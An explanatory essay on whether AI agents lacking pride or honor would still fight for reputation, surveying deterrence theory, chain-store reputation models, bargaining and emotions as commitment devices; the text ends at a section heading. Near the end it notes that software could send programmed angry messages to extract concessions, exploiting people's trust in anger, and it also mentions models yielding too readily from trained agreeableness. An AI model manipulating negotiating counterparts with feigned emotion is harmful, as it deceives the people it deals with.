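# Would AI agents without pride or honor still fight for reputation?

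## The question and the ideas it depends on

Fighting for reputation means accepting the risk of losing more in a conflict than the disputed thing is worth, so that others will be less likely to start disputes later. Political scientists have long studied this behavior in states, and they usually explain it by a mix of calculation and feelings such as pride, honor and fear of humiliation. AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals by acting on their own, may have none of those feelings. Whether they would still fight for reputation depends on how much of the human behavior those feelings explain.

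Suppose an agent holds something worth 1 to it, and a rival demands it. If the agent surrenders the thing, it loses 1. If it fights, it keeps the thing but loses 3 in the fight, assuming for simplicity that fighting always succeeds. Fighting leaves the agent 2 worse off than surrendering, so an agent that cared only about the outcome of this one encounter would surrender.

Now suppose ten more rivals are watching, each with a similar claim. If the agent surrenders, and all ten then press their claims and it gives way each time, it loses 11 in total. If it fights today and this keeps all ten away, it loses 3. Fighting loses less than surrendering as long as it deters more than two of the ten.

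That sum depends on the assumption that rivals who see the agent fight will expect it to fight again. But the agent would lose 3 by fighting tomorrow as well, and a rival who knows this might reason that it would rather give way. Game theorists have worked out when rivals will still expect a fight despite this reasoning, and their models deserve separate treatment.

Real disputes can follow the same pattern. In 431 BCE Sparta demanded that Athens rescind a minor economic measure against a neighboring city. Pericles urged the Athenians to refuse. He denied that this would mean war "over a trifle", arguing that a concession made out of fear would bring a larger demand. Dafoe (2012) opens *Resolve, Reputation, and War* with this speech and reports that he has yet to find a war in which concern for reputation did not appear to play a major role. This is a strong claim, but the sample is skewed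 because it leaves out disputes that ended when one side quietly conceded.

### Resolve, reputation and honor

Resolve is the willingness to accept losses in a conflict rather than give way. People easily confuse it with strength or aggressiveness. Dafoe separates it from both by defining it as the probability that a state will use force once it is in a crisis. By this definition, a weak state that enters few disputes but rarely backs down can have more resolve than a powerful, aggressive state that starts many and often backs down.

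The clearest guide to the related terms is *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, a review article by the political scientists Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014). It defines a reputation as a belief that others hold about an actor's traits or tendencies, based on its past behavior. A reputation for resolve is the belief that an actor will probably stand firm in a given class of disputes. Observers help to define that class. The article gives the example of the disputed Senkaku islands. Failing to defend them does little harm to America's reputation if nobody thinks the American commitment to Japan covers them, but it does harm that reputation if China or Japan thinks so, whatever Washington meant.

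Following the game theorist Barry O'Neill, Dafoe and colleagues treat prestige as a belief about beliefs, in which everyone thinks that everyone thinks the actor has some good quality. Status is a position relative to a comparison group, and it carries expectations about who will defer to whom. An actor can invest in its reputation or prestige, but the community grants status, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with recent conduct. Permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, keep their seats even after a humiliating year.

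Honor is the hardest of these to define. O'Neill separates personal honor, which is having certain admired qualities, from social honor, which is the group's belief that one has them. The qualities vary by culture but generally include readiness to use force in defense and retaliation, keeping one's commitments, and caring about being thought honorable. A machine might lack the last of these. An agent with no feelings can have a reputation, prestige and status, because these depend on what others think of it. It would lack any wish to have them for their own sake, which Dafoe and colleagues call an intrinsic motive. An instrumental motive, wanting the reputation for what it brings, requires only that the agent care about later outcomes. In the rest of this discussion, a dispassionate agent is one that values the outcomes at stake, now and later, but attaches no value to pride, revenge or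 respect.

A reputation for not backing down also differs from a reputation for doing what one says, which Dafoe and colleagues call a signaling reputation. An actor builds the first by being obstinate, for instance by fighting hard over every colony, and the second by carrying out its explicit threats and promises, including promises to be lenient or to repay a debt. Suppose the agent in the example announces that it will surrender anything worth less than 2 and fight for everything else. If it then hands over the disputed item, which is worth 1, its signaling reputation is intact, but nobody will now think it stubborn about small things, and rivals may well come for the rest of them. If it instead announces that it will fight for everything, it must lose 3 defending an item worth 1 or be exposed as a bluffer.

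So a reputation for keeping one's word lets an agent choose where to draw the line, which is an advantage over never backing down on anything, but drawing it low still has drawbacks. In practice, this reputation also overlaps with a reputation for resolve. Dafoe's own dissertation describes a reputation for resolve as one for being willing to fight over the issues to which one commits, which is close to keeping one's word.

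### Face and linked commitments

The best-known case for fighting over small stakes comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he argues that a country's threats are interdependent. During the Cold War, he writes, the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe it would react in another. He calls this link "face". For him, the loss of face that mattered in abandoning Berlin or Formosa (now Taiwan) was the loss of Soviet belief that America would later do elsewhere what it was insisting it would do.

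This notion of reputation is less emotional than the everyday one. Schelling says it would be bad for Europeans or Latin Americans to think Americans cowardly, but far worse for the United States to lose its reputation with Soviet leaders, because American deterrence depended on what those leaders expected. In a deliberately fanciful example, he argues that, apart from any attachment to Californians, the United States would have to defend California because it could not give the state up and still persuade the Soviets that Oregon, Florida or Maine was out of reach. He thinks deterrence often works by giving other places some of California's status.

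The same logic can trap the party that uses it. Quemoy is a small island just off the Chinese mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held after losing the civil war. The United States had no real wish to take risks for it and might have preferred to see it fall in 1949. But once it became an issue, the American government thought that giving it up under pressure would do too much damage, and Chiang deepened the commitment by moving some of his best troops there. Schelling also saw limits to this logic. A Congress that passed a solemn resolution for every small piece of the world would "cheapen the currency", and some retreats are tolerable. The West lost something by not fighting over the Berlin Wall, but its obligation there had been vague enough to read narrowly.

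This argument doesn't require anyone to feel proud. Schelling often mentions honor, prestige and outrage, but mostly as things a government can deliberately attach to a commitment so that it would lose more by retreating. That leaves open whether a party with no sense of honor could do the same, a question that belongs with the idea of emotions as commitment devices. The argument does depend on adversaries taking one retreat as a sign that another will follow, and scholars of international relations disagree about whether they do.

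### Why rational parties fight at all

Schelling explains why a party might refuse to yield, but not why the two sides fail to strike a deal. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard form of that puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars bring losses to both sides, so he asks what stops them from agreeing beforehand on whatever the war would have settled and avoiding those losses.

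In his illustration, two parties are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each party (half of $100, less $20), and any split that gives each between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, the prize is worth 1, and the costs of war are *c*A and *c*B, then both sides prefer a deal to war when A's share is between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Such a range always exists if war costs something, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

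Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties might still fail to reach a bargain. They may not trust each other to keep it, especially when one of them is growing stronger. Or each may know something that the other cannot check, such as how much it minds the losses from fighting, and have reason to lie about it. Asking does not help, because a party that would back down has reason to claim that it would fight. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Berlin gave such warnings little weight. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have blustered whether or not it meant to fight.

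Words are therefore less convincing than an act that harms whoever takes it. In Fearon's account, a leader might rationally choose war for the sake of reputation if making a deal in one dispute would lead other states to conclude that the leader has a lot to lose by using force. Fearon notes that scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. He applies the same logic to small peoples such as the Finns and the Chechens, who fought losing wars against a much larger power and so showed that they were hard to subjugate.

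Suppose one of the two parties in his $100 example also has other rivals, and a public fight is worth $50 to it in later dealings with them. War is now worth $80 to that party and still $30 to the other. The total is $110, but there is only $100 to divide, so no split satisfies both. If the later gain were $30, war would be worth $60 and $30, and a settlement would still be possible. A settlement exists only if the later gain is no more than $40, the amount the two would together spend on the fight.

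### Two explanations

That arithmetic is the same wherever the $50 comes from. It could be the value of concessions the party will not have to make later, or the value a proud party places on not having backed down. The two main explanations of fighting for reputation differ over which source matters more.

The structural explanation attributes fighting for reputation to the situation, in which there are many counterparts, repeated disputes, observers, and doubt about who will give way. Schelling's linked commitments are an explanation of this kind, as is the political scientist Barbara Walter's work on separatism. Using data on all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002, Walter found in *Building Reputation* (2006) that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a challenger when the country had many ethnic groups and when the land that might later come under dispute was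 valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third. In a later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter interprets Indonesia's wars against East Timor and Aceh as signals to the country's other minorities. Later studies have cast doubt on the argument, as Bormann and Savun acknowledge in a paper that tries to define the conditions under which it holds. It is still a good example of a structural explanation, because it predicts variation in fighting from the number of possible future opponents, without reference to anyone's feelings.

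Richard Ned Lebow, a theorist of international relations, holds the psychological view. *Why Nations Fight* (Lebow, 2012) starts from the Greek idea of *thumos*, or spirit, a drive for self-esteem that people satisfy by winning honor or standing. Lebow grants that states have no psyches, but argues that the people who run them or identify with them do, and that these people feel better about themselves when their country wins. He coded the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. Standing was a primary or secondary motive in 62, revenge in another 11, security in 19 and material interest in 8. In *The Past and Future of War*, he concludes that the evidence offers no support for rationalist theories of war.

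Psychologists have found something similar in individuals. Nisbett and Cohen's *Culture of Honor* (1996) describes elements of culture in the American South that foster violence in defense of honor. In three experiments reported in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues had an accomplice bump into white male students at the University of Michigan and swear at them. Students who had grown up in the North were relatively unaffected, while Southerners reacted much more strongly. Both groups faced the same stranger and the same stakes, so the difference must lie in the students themselves.

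Lebow's count is weaker evidence against the structural view than it looks. A leader who goes to war for standing may want it because it feels good or because others will defer to them, and Lebow remarks that standing confers influence. Dafoe and colleagues think the debate about instrumental and intrinsic motives is largely futile, because the two are so intertwined in human beings. Evidence that a motive varies with culture, works through emotion or leads to disaster does not show that it serves no purpose. Their view seems right about people, but an agent built without the feelings would have at most the instrumental motive, so the explanations would make different predictions about it.

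The two explanations predict different behavior from the agent with an item worth 1, a fighting cost of 3 and ten rivals watching. If the structural explanation is right, a dispassionate agent will fight whenever the rivals are unsure about it and a fight would deter enough of them. It will stop when nobody is watching or no further disputes lie ahead. If the psychological explanation is right, the same agent will hand over the item every time, because it lacks the pride or honor that made people refuse. Only disputes with an audience can distinguish the explanations, since both predict that a dispassionate agent gives way when unobserved.

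Intermediate positions are probably more plausible than either extreme. Feelings might strengthen an incentive that exists without them. Or they might be necessary to make a threat believable, in which case an agent without them would see the advantage of a fierce reputation but be unable to get one.

### What "would AI agents fight?" asks

The question about AI agents combines three others that can have different answers. Does a party without emotions have any incentive to fight for reputation? Will real AI systems respond to that incentive? Will their circumstances resemble those in which people and states have fought?

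Whether agents without pride have an incentive to fight for reputation is a theoretical question, and models of idealized players can settle much of it. Real AI systems may not behave like those players. A language model learns from human writing, much of it about insults, feuds and standing firm, so it might act out pride that it does not feel. It might also give way too readily because its training rewarded being agreeable. In either case, its behavior would be weak evidence of what a dispassionate agent ought to do.

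Circumstances could matter more than either. The structural explanation needs observers who remember, counterparts who come back, and private information that a fight can reveal. A software agent may have far more counterparts than any state and far better records, but it may also be open to inspection. If rivals could read its true cost of fighting from its code, then on Fearon's account they would learn nothing new from a fight, and giving up 3 to keep 1 would be as foolish as it first looked.

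## What game theory predicts for agents with no emotions

Game theory is well suited to the question of when rivals will expect a second fight, because the players in most of its models act without emotion. Each one picks whatever brings it the highest total payoff and expects the others to do the same. If players like these fight for reputation, pride isn't needed to explain it. The best-known early result, however, was that they would never fight for reputation.

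### The chain-store game

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten published a story about a chain of shops. As Trockel (1986) retells it in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, the chain has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor can open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and everyone sees each outcome. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 by investing elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0.

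Fighting looks like a sensible investment. Suppose the chain fights the first seven competitors and this deters the next nine. Trockel points out that the chain then earns 9 × 5 = 45, even if it makes nothing in the last four towns. That is more than the 20 × 2 = 40 it would earn by sharing every time.

Selten's argument against this plan starts with the last town. In the twentieth town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market, and the twentieth competitor, who can work this out, will enter. Nothing the chain does in the nineteenth town can change that outcome, so it has no reason to fight in the nineteenth town either. The nineteenth competitor knows this and enters too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier town, back to the first. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing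 only their own strategy. This game has only one equilibrium that avoids threats the chain would not want to carry out, and in it every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

Selten accepted the logic but disliked the conclusion. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes him saying that he would try deterrence himself in the chain's place. He had the impression that mathematically trained people see that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

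The induction depends on the strong assumptions that everyone knows which town is last and that the chain's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Under these assumptions, a competitor who has watched the chain fight a dozen price wars that the induction rules out will still expect it to share the market next time. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, attribute the paradox to this unshakable confidence.

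### A five percent chance of obstinacy

Milgrom and Roberts published their answer in the same journal issue as Kreps and Wilson's companion paper, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). Both pairs kept Selten's game but let the competitors suspect, at least slightly, that the chain always fights. In Kreps and Wilson's paper, a chain that always fights is calculating, and it fights because its payoffs are higher in a price war than when it shares the market.

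In a small version of the game, an incumbent holds 20 markets, and 20 entrants decide in turn whether to challenge it. In each market an ordinary incumbent gets 2 if nobody challenges it, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights. An entrant gets 0.5 if the incumbent gives way, −0.5 if the incumbent fights and 0 if it stays out. At the start, the entrants think there is a 5% chance that the incumbent is obstinate. This probability is the incumbent's reputation, and entrants revise it after every fight.

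Kreps and Wilson show that, in equilibrium, an entrant stays out if the incumbent's reputation is above 0.5 to the power *n* and enters if it is below, where *n* is the number of entrants left, counting the current one. (The 0.5 is the entrant's gain from unopposed entry, so a different gain would change the rule.) Since 0.5⁵ is about 3% and 0.5⁴ is about 6%, a 5% reputation keeps out the first 16 entrants but not the seventeenth, when four remain. The table shows the game from there if the incumbent keeps fighting.

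| Entrants left, counting this one | Incumbent's reputation | Chance that entry leads to a fight | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 6 | 5% | 100% | Stays out |
| 5 | 5% | 80% | Stays out |
| 4 | 5% | 40% | Enters |
| 3, after one fight | 12.5% | 50% | Indifferent |
| 2, after two fights | 25% | 50% | Indifferent |
| 1, after three fights | 50% | 50% | Indifferent |

When four entrants are left, the 40% chance of a fight is the 5% chance that the incumbent is obstinate, plus the 95% chance that it is ordinary times the roughly 37% chance that an ordinary incumbent fights. If the incumbent fights, entrants raise their estimate that it is obstinate from 5% to 12.5%, because the obstinate type accounts for 5 of the 40 percentage points.

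An ordinary incumbent chooses at random here because neither always fighting nor never fighting would work. If it always fought at this point, entrants would learn nothing from the fight. Its reputation would stay at 5%, too low to deter the next entrant, and it would have lost 1 for no benefit. If it never fought, a fight would prove that the incumbent was obstinate, so an ordinary one would gain by fighting. In equilibrium it fights with a probability between 0 and 1, and the next entrant's choice keeps it indifferent between fighting and not fighting. After a fight, that entrant stays out half the time, which is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the incumbent, exactly what it lost by fighting.

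An ordinary incumbent therefore expects to earn 32 over the 20 markets, compared with nothing in Selten's version of the game. It rarely fights, because the prospect of a fight keeps most entrants out. If it gives way to the seventeenth entrant, as it does 63% of the time, everyone knows it is ordinary, the last three entrants come in unopposed, and the whole game passes without a fight.

The number of exposed markets at the end depends on the initial doubt and hardly at all on the length of the game. With 2,000 markets and the same 5% chance of obstinacy, the incumbent would still face trouble only in the last four. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would face trouble in the last nine. Milgrom and Roberts calculate a similar limit for an incumbent that fights every time. If staying out is worth at least three quarters as much as unopposed entry, the incumbent will have to fight at most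 four times when entrants initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance of obstinacy, nine times with one in a million, and 14 with one in a billion, no matter how many markets it has.

The same model applies to the agent from the introductory example, which loses 1 by surrendering an item and 3 by fighting. Relative to surrendering, it gains 1 from an undisturbed encounter and loses 2 from a fight. The gain is therefore half the loss, whereas in the example above it was twice the loss. Kreps and Wilson find that early rivals still stay away in such a case as long as enough encounters remain, although play near the end becomes more complicated.

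### Where the doubt comes from

In these models, players without emotions fight because others might mistake them for players who always fight. The prediction therefore depends on others having a reason to suspect that some players always fight.

Doubt about how much a fight would hurt the incumbent does not always give it a reason to fight for reputation. Milgrom and Roberts gave each ordinary firm a private cost of fighting, which could be high or low but was always above zero. Every one of those firms would share the last market, so Selten's induction still goes through. Milgrom and Roberts therefore had to add a small chance that the firm fights automatically. In the companion paper, doubt about payoffs is enough because one of the possible incumbents prefers fighting even in the last market.

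So the observers must think the agent might fight even in its last dispute, though they need not suspect it of madness or pride. Suppose rivals believe that the agent would lose 3 by fighting, but allow a 5% chance that it would lose only 0.5. An agent that loses only 0.5 would defend an item worth 1 every time, with or without an audience, and an agent that loses 3 can imitate it. Milgrom and Roberts list other reasons why a firm might fight regardless of its apparent interest: it may be playing a larger game that outsiders cannot see, it may have committed itself in advance, several managers may be deciding together without maximizing anything in particular, or it may be wrong about how entrants will respond.

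A rival who knows that an incumbent would rather share a market than fight may still stay out, as long as that knowledge is not common knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts construct a case with two entrants and an incumbent who would rather share. The first entrant knows this. The second may or may not know it, and the incumbent cannot tell which. Sharing with the first entrant would reveal to the second that the incumbent is harmless, so both would enter and the incumbent would gain nothing. If the incumbent fights, it loses 0.2, but an uninformed second entrant could not rule out that it prefers fighting and would stay out, which gains the incumbent 1. With even odds that the second entrant is uninformed, fighting yields 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. The incumbent is therefore ready to fight, and the first entrant, expecting this, stays out. An AI agent that discloses its true payoffs to one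 counterpart might therefore still have reason to fight that counterpart, if others who had not seen the disclosure were watching.

More seriously, the prediction that agents will fight depends on observers finding it plausible that some agents will always fight. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeler could produce almost any behavior by choosing the right small doubt about what an agent is like, and they admitted that game theory doesn't help in choosing it. If observers suspected instead that some agents are always generous, an ordinary agent might invest in looking generous. It is easy to believe that some people will always fight, because most people have met someone who will not let an insult go, and a calculating person can pass for one. This somewhat blurs the line between the structural and psychological explanations, since proud people may create the doubt that lets everyone else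 bluff. In a population of agents all known to be dispassionate, the doubt would have to come from somewhere else, such as hidden payoffs, unknown instructions or faulty programming.

### Where fights break out

Milgrom and Roberts expect fights to be rare when only one side has a reputation to protect, because the threat alone deters all but the toughest entrants. They allow two exceptions. Some entrants have such poor alternatives that they would come in even if they were sure of a fight. And if entrants also think that the incumbent might be one that never fights, one of them will probably test it early on. A single fight then deters further tests for a long time.

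Fights become much more common when both sides have reputations. Kreps and Wilson study a single challenger who can repeatedly press the same incumbent over a fixed period. Each side suspects that the other may never give up. An incumbent that gives way once will face entry until the period ends, and a challenger that backs off once has shown that threats work on it. So both sides hold on, each hoping the other will give up first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Dafoe and colleagues describe conflict between states similarly, as a "contest of expectations".

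The formulas show how much fighting to expect. Suppose the payoffs are those of the worked example, spread evenly over the period, and each side has a 5% chance of being obstinate. The challenger is then the weaker party, because the incumbent has more to gain from outlasting it. The challenger drops its claim at once in 78% of cases. In the other 22% the two fight, on average for about 40% of the period. If the challenger's chance of being obstinate is instead 22% and the incumbent's is still 5%, the two are evenly matched, so neither gives in at the start and a fight is certain.

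On average, an ordinary player gains nothing from such a fight, because the losses from fighting use up the whole value of winning. At every moment, the small chance that the other side will give up in the next instant just balances the loss from holding on for that instant, so the player would do equally well by quitting immediately.

Kreps and Wilson add that this happens only if both sides have a stake in the future. When the incumbent faces a series of challengers who are all of the same type and each play only once, the first challenger has little reason to bluff and nearly always stays out if it is weak. The incumbent will face more challengers, so it will quite often fight the first few who enter to keep later ones from bluffing.

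*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applies the idea to bargaining. Two players are dividing a sum of money, and each may be an obstinate type who insists on a certain share and rejects anything less. An ordinary player can pretend to be obstinate by making the same demand. If the demands add up to more than the whole sum, the first player to drop the pretense accepts the other's terms, so the negotiation also becomes a war of attrition.

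Suppose two bargainers each demand 60%, each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, and one discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 15%. By Abreu and Gul's formulas, the impatient player gives in immediately 86% of the time. Otherwise they can hold out for up to ten years, and the delay makes the settlement worth less to both. If the chance of obstinacy falls to 1%, the probability of immediate surrender rises to 95%, and at one in a thousand it reaches 99%. Abreu and Gul prove that delay and waste disappear as this chance approaches zero. In bargaining, then, a tiny chance of obstinacy mostly affects who gets what, while long fights require a fair chance that both sides are obstinate. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) found in *Bargaining and reputation* that human subjects in laboratory bargaining do imitate obstinate types.

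### Why the parties do not settle

The two sides in the chain-store game cannot negotiate, but real parties can, and a fight wastes resources they could have divided. In Fearon's $100 example, a settlement becomes impossible if fighting is worth an extra $50 to one party in its later dealings. Whether a settlement is really impossible depends on who would get the $50 if there were no fight.

Suppose other rivals who see a party yield would later extract $50 in concessions from it. A settlement is still better than war for everyone taken together, because it saves the $40 that the two sides would spend on fighting, while the $50 only moves from the party that yielded to the other rivals. The other rivals would even benefit from paying that party something to settle. But they are not part of the negotiation, they may not know of one another, and some of them may not exist yet. The two parties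 who are negotiating can do better by fighting, at the other rivals' expense.

The result changes if the present opponent is the only one who will ever return with further demands. War is worth $80 to the party that fears for its reputation, including the $50 that its reputation protects, and $30 to the opponent. After a settlement, the opponent would collect that $50 itself. It can therefore leave the other party $85 of the $100 and take $15 now and $50 later, for a total of $65. Both sides do better than they would in a war. A deal is possible because the opponent gains what the other party loses in reputation and can compensate it for the loss.

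In practice such a deal could easily fail. The opponent has to pay the compensation up front, because it cannot commit to making no further demands. It also has to know how much to pay, and the side that fears for its reputation has an incentive to exaggerate. If the opponent guesses that reputation is worth $20 to the other side, it will expect any offer above $50 to be accepted. It might then offer $60 and end up in a war if the guess is too low. A strong opponent that is likely to return has more to compensate for than a weak one, so its demands could meet more resistance even though it would win a fight more easily.

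The parties can also settle in secret. If nobody else learns who gave way, the extra $50 is no longer at risk and the original range of settlements returns. But this works only while outsiders do not suspect hidden deals. Once they do, they will be less impressed by a party that has never visibly retreated.

### Disputes with no last round

Selten's induction starts from a final dispute. Few real relationships have a known final dispute, and without one, players without emotions can fight for reputation even when everybody knows their payoffs exactly.

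Milgrom and Roberts show this with a version of the chain-store game that never ends. Suppose entrants stay out as long as the incumbent has never given way, and all come in once it has. An incumbent facing a challenge compares the loss from one fight with the value of being left alone from then on. If it values each period at a fraction *ρ* of the one before, being left alone is worth *ρv*/(1 − *ρ*), where *v* is the value of one unchallenged market. With the payoffs used earlier, where *v* is 2 and a fight loses 1, fighting is worthwhile whenever *ρ* is above one third. *ρ* can also stand for the chance that there will be another dispute. A completely patient agent would therefore fight if it thought each dispute had more than a one-third chance of being followed by another.

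An incumbent will accept a smaller loss per fight if some entrants will come in regardless. When the horizon is long, Milgrom and Roberts find that a firm will accept a loss per fight of up to *ρ*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *ρ*(1 − *q*)) times the value of an unchallenged market, where *q* is the share of entrants who would enter even if they were certain to be fought. For *ρ* = 0.9, this multiple is 9 if every entrant can be deterred, about 4.3 if a tenth cannot, and only 0.8 if half cannot. An agent surrounded by desperate or reckless rivals has much less reason to build a reputation, because it would have to keep fighting anyway.

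The endless game has peaceful equilibria too. If all entrants expect the incumbent to give way whatever it has done in the past, fighting cannot change their minds, so the incumbent gives way, as they expected. Milgrom and Roberts show that there are infinitely many equilibria between these extremes. For example, the incumbent might concede every hundredth market and defend all the others. In that equilibrium, fighting over a market it was supposed to concede damages its reputation as much as giving way on one it was supposed to defend.

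Milgrom and Roberts saw this variety as a defect, because a theory that allows every outcome makes no prediction, and it was one reason they preferred the game with a known end. But it also shows that agents without emotions can rationally fight for reputation, or never fight, even if there is no chance that any of them is an obstinate type. Their choice depends on their shared expectations, and these could come from history, a convention or a designed rule.

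Trockel reaches a similar conclusion for the 20-town game. In his version, the chain chooses its response before it knows whether the competitor will enter. He argues that this is the same decision, since the response matters only if the competitor enters. Deterrence is then an equilibrium even when the game has a known end and everyone knows the payoffs. It requires the last competitor to believe that the chain has already settled on a response it would regret, which is reasonable for a chain that acts on standing instructions but hard to accept for one that can reconsider.

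### When observers have other evidence

In all the models so far, observers learn about the agent only from its conduct. Observers usually have other sources, such as leaked documents, former employees and financial accounts. Dilmé and Kolb's *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (November 2026) works out the consequences by adding a public signal at the end of every period to the finite chain-store game with an obstinate type. The signal is noisy evidence about whether the incumbent is obstinate, and the incumbent cannot influence it.

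Without such signals, a patient enough incumbent can deter entrants however much it loses in each fight, as long as the game is long enough. With them, if a fight loses the incumbent more than a certain amount, deterrence fails for any incumbent that starts with a low enough reputation, no matter how long the game is and even if the incumbent is perfectly patient. This is because an ordinary incumbent's reputation declines even if it never makes a mistake. In a long game, nearly everyone will eventually learn from the signals that it is ordinary, so the benefit of fighting is temporary and justifies only a limited loss.

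Deterrence can survive fairly informative signals about the incumbent's type. Assume the payoffs of the worked example, a very patient incumbent, and signals that follow a bell curve, with a different average for the obstinate type than for the ordinary type. Dilmé and Kolb's conditions then guarantee full deterrence in the long run if the two averages are less than about 0.96 standard deviations apart. At that distance, 20 signals would leave observers in little doubt about the incumbent's type. The limit falls to about 0.48 standard deviations if the incumbent loses 10 instead of 1 in a fight, and to 0.16 if it loses 100. Deterrence may survive somewhat stronger signals than these limits allow. In general, the less an incumbent loses by fighting, the more outside evidence its reputation can withstand.

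Where deterrence fails, entrants in very long games challenge an ordinary incumbent in almost every period. There are also more fights than in the original model. When bad news lowers the incumbent's reputation below the level that deters entry, an entrant comes in, and the incumbent sometimes fights to restore its reputation. The news then starts to wear that reputation down again. Once the incumbent gives way, entrants know it is ordinary and the fighting stops.

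Dilmé and Kolb still assume that everyone correctly sees every fight and every retreat. In the models with perfect observation, a single retreat ruins a reputation for good, and Kreps and Wilson think this fragility is part of what makes reputation powerful. If observers sometimes mistake a fight for a retreat or the reverse, one apparent retreat proves little. A reputation then survives accidents better, but an agent with a good one also has an incentive to retreat now and then and let observers assume they misread it. An agent that does this regularly will appear to retreat more often than an obstinate one, and over enough disputes observers should notice. Its reputation would eventually fade, though perhaps too late to matter to the agent.

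### What the structural explanation needs

Dispassionate agents have reason to fight for reputation when most of the following hold, and the incentive weakens or disappears as they fail.

- The agent expects further disputes. They can be with many counterparts or with one who keeps coming back, since Kreps and Wilson find that in the one-sided game this makes no difference. If everyone knows which dispute is the last, the incentive fades as it approaches.
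- Later counterparts learn how earlier disputes ended. A fight that nobody hears about has no value as a warning, and neither does one that observers cannot tell from a retreat.
- Observers think it possible that the agent would fight even with nothing further to gain. If there is no known last dispute, a shared expectation that fighters go on fighting can take the place of this doubt.
- The agent cares enough about the future. Being left alone from the next dispute onward has to be worth more to it than the fight loses.
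- Its rivals dislike fights and have something better to do. Against rivals who will press their claims anyway, a reputation for resolve buys little.
- Observers have no easier way to find out what the agent is like. Outside evidence lowers the price that it is worth paying for a reputation, and complete, commonly known evidence brings back Selten's result wherever there is a known end.
- The parties cannot settle the reputational loss between themselves, because third parties would collect the gains from a retreat, or because the opponent cannot tell how large the loss is or promise not to return.

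## Whether pride and honor are themselves strategic tools

In the previous section's models, a dispassionate agent can profit from a fierce reputation if observers suspect that it might fight even with nothing further to gain. Proud and angry people do fight in such situations, and some economists argue that the purpose of pride and anger is to make them do so. If the economists are right, a quick temper is one way of carrying out the strategy, so psychology and strategy are not rival explanations for fighting over small stakes.

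### How anger makes a threat believable

The idea that emotions can be strategic tools goes back to Schelling's work on commitment, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer applied to emotions in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Robert Frank, also an economist, combined it with evolutionary biology in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the example of a house seller who gets a low offer. A calm seller can threaten to break off the sale, but the buyer may doubt the threat, since carrying it out would leave the seller with nothing. A seller who trembles, shouts and slams the door looks capable of wrecking the sale out of rage, and the buyer may raise the offer to prevent that.

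The same steps apply to the agent that holds an item worth 1 and would lose 3 in a fight. Suppose there is only one rival, with no audience and no later dispute. A calm agent would then surrender, and the rival can work this out, so it ignores any threat. But if giving way would enrage the agent as much as losing another 2.5, surrender feels like a loss of 3.5, which is worse than losing 3, so the agent will fight. A rival that can see this and dislikes fights leaves the item alone. This works even in a final dispute, where, by Selten's argument, a calm agent has no reason to fight.

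A temper can also leave an agent worse off. If the rival presses on anyway, the angry agent loses 3, while a calm one would have lost 1. The temper makes the agent materially better off only if it deters more than two thirds of the rivals who would otherwise have taken the item. So the rival has to see the anger before it decides, and it has to be able to back off, which an equally angry rival might not do.

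The display must also be hard to fake. Suppose the rival gains 1 by taking the item unopposed and loses 1 in a fight, so it stays away if a fight is more likely than not. If a fifth of all agents have a real temper and always show it, the display deters rivals as long as fewer than a quarter of the calm agents can imitate it. Beyond that point, most agents showing anger are bluffing, so rivals ignore the display, and the agents with real tempers do worse than if they had none.

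In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed and DeScioli tested whether an angry face makes a demand more credible. Participants played an online ultimatum game for one dollar, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or destroys the whole sum. Before proposing, participants saw a written demand and a short video of the other player's face. When the demand was for 70%, they offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral, but the face made no difference when the demand was for half. People often reject offers below half even without a threat, so Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger adds credibility only when the demand would otherwise be doubted.

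The result supports the idea that anger lends weight to threats, but it casts some doubt on the claim that anger is hard to fake, because the other player was an actress the experimenters had trained to make the expression. Jang and Bottom's *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* summarizes recent experiments and reports that programmed angry messages also make negotiators concede more, even though no one feels the anger. People may trust anger because in ordinary life it is usually real. If so, software that can easily send angry messages could exploit that trust for a while and then destroy it.

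Words alone may become more binding when people have feelings about them. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which stated threats interact with beliefs and emotions, and can have large effects where standard analysis predicts none.

### How a taste for conflict can spread

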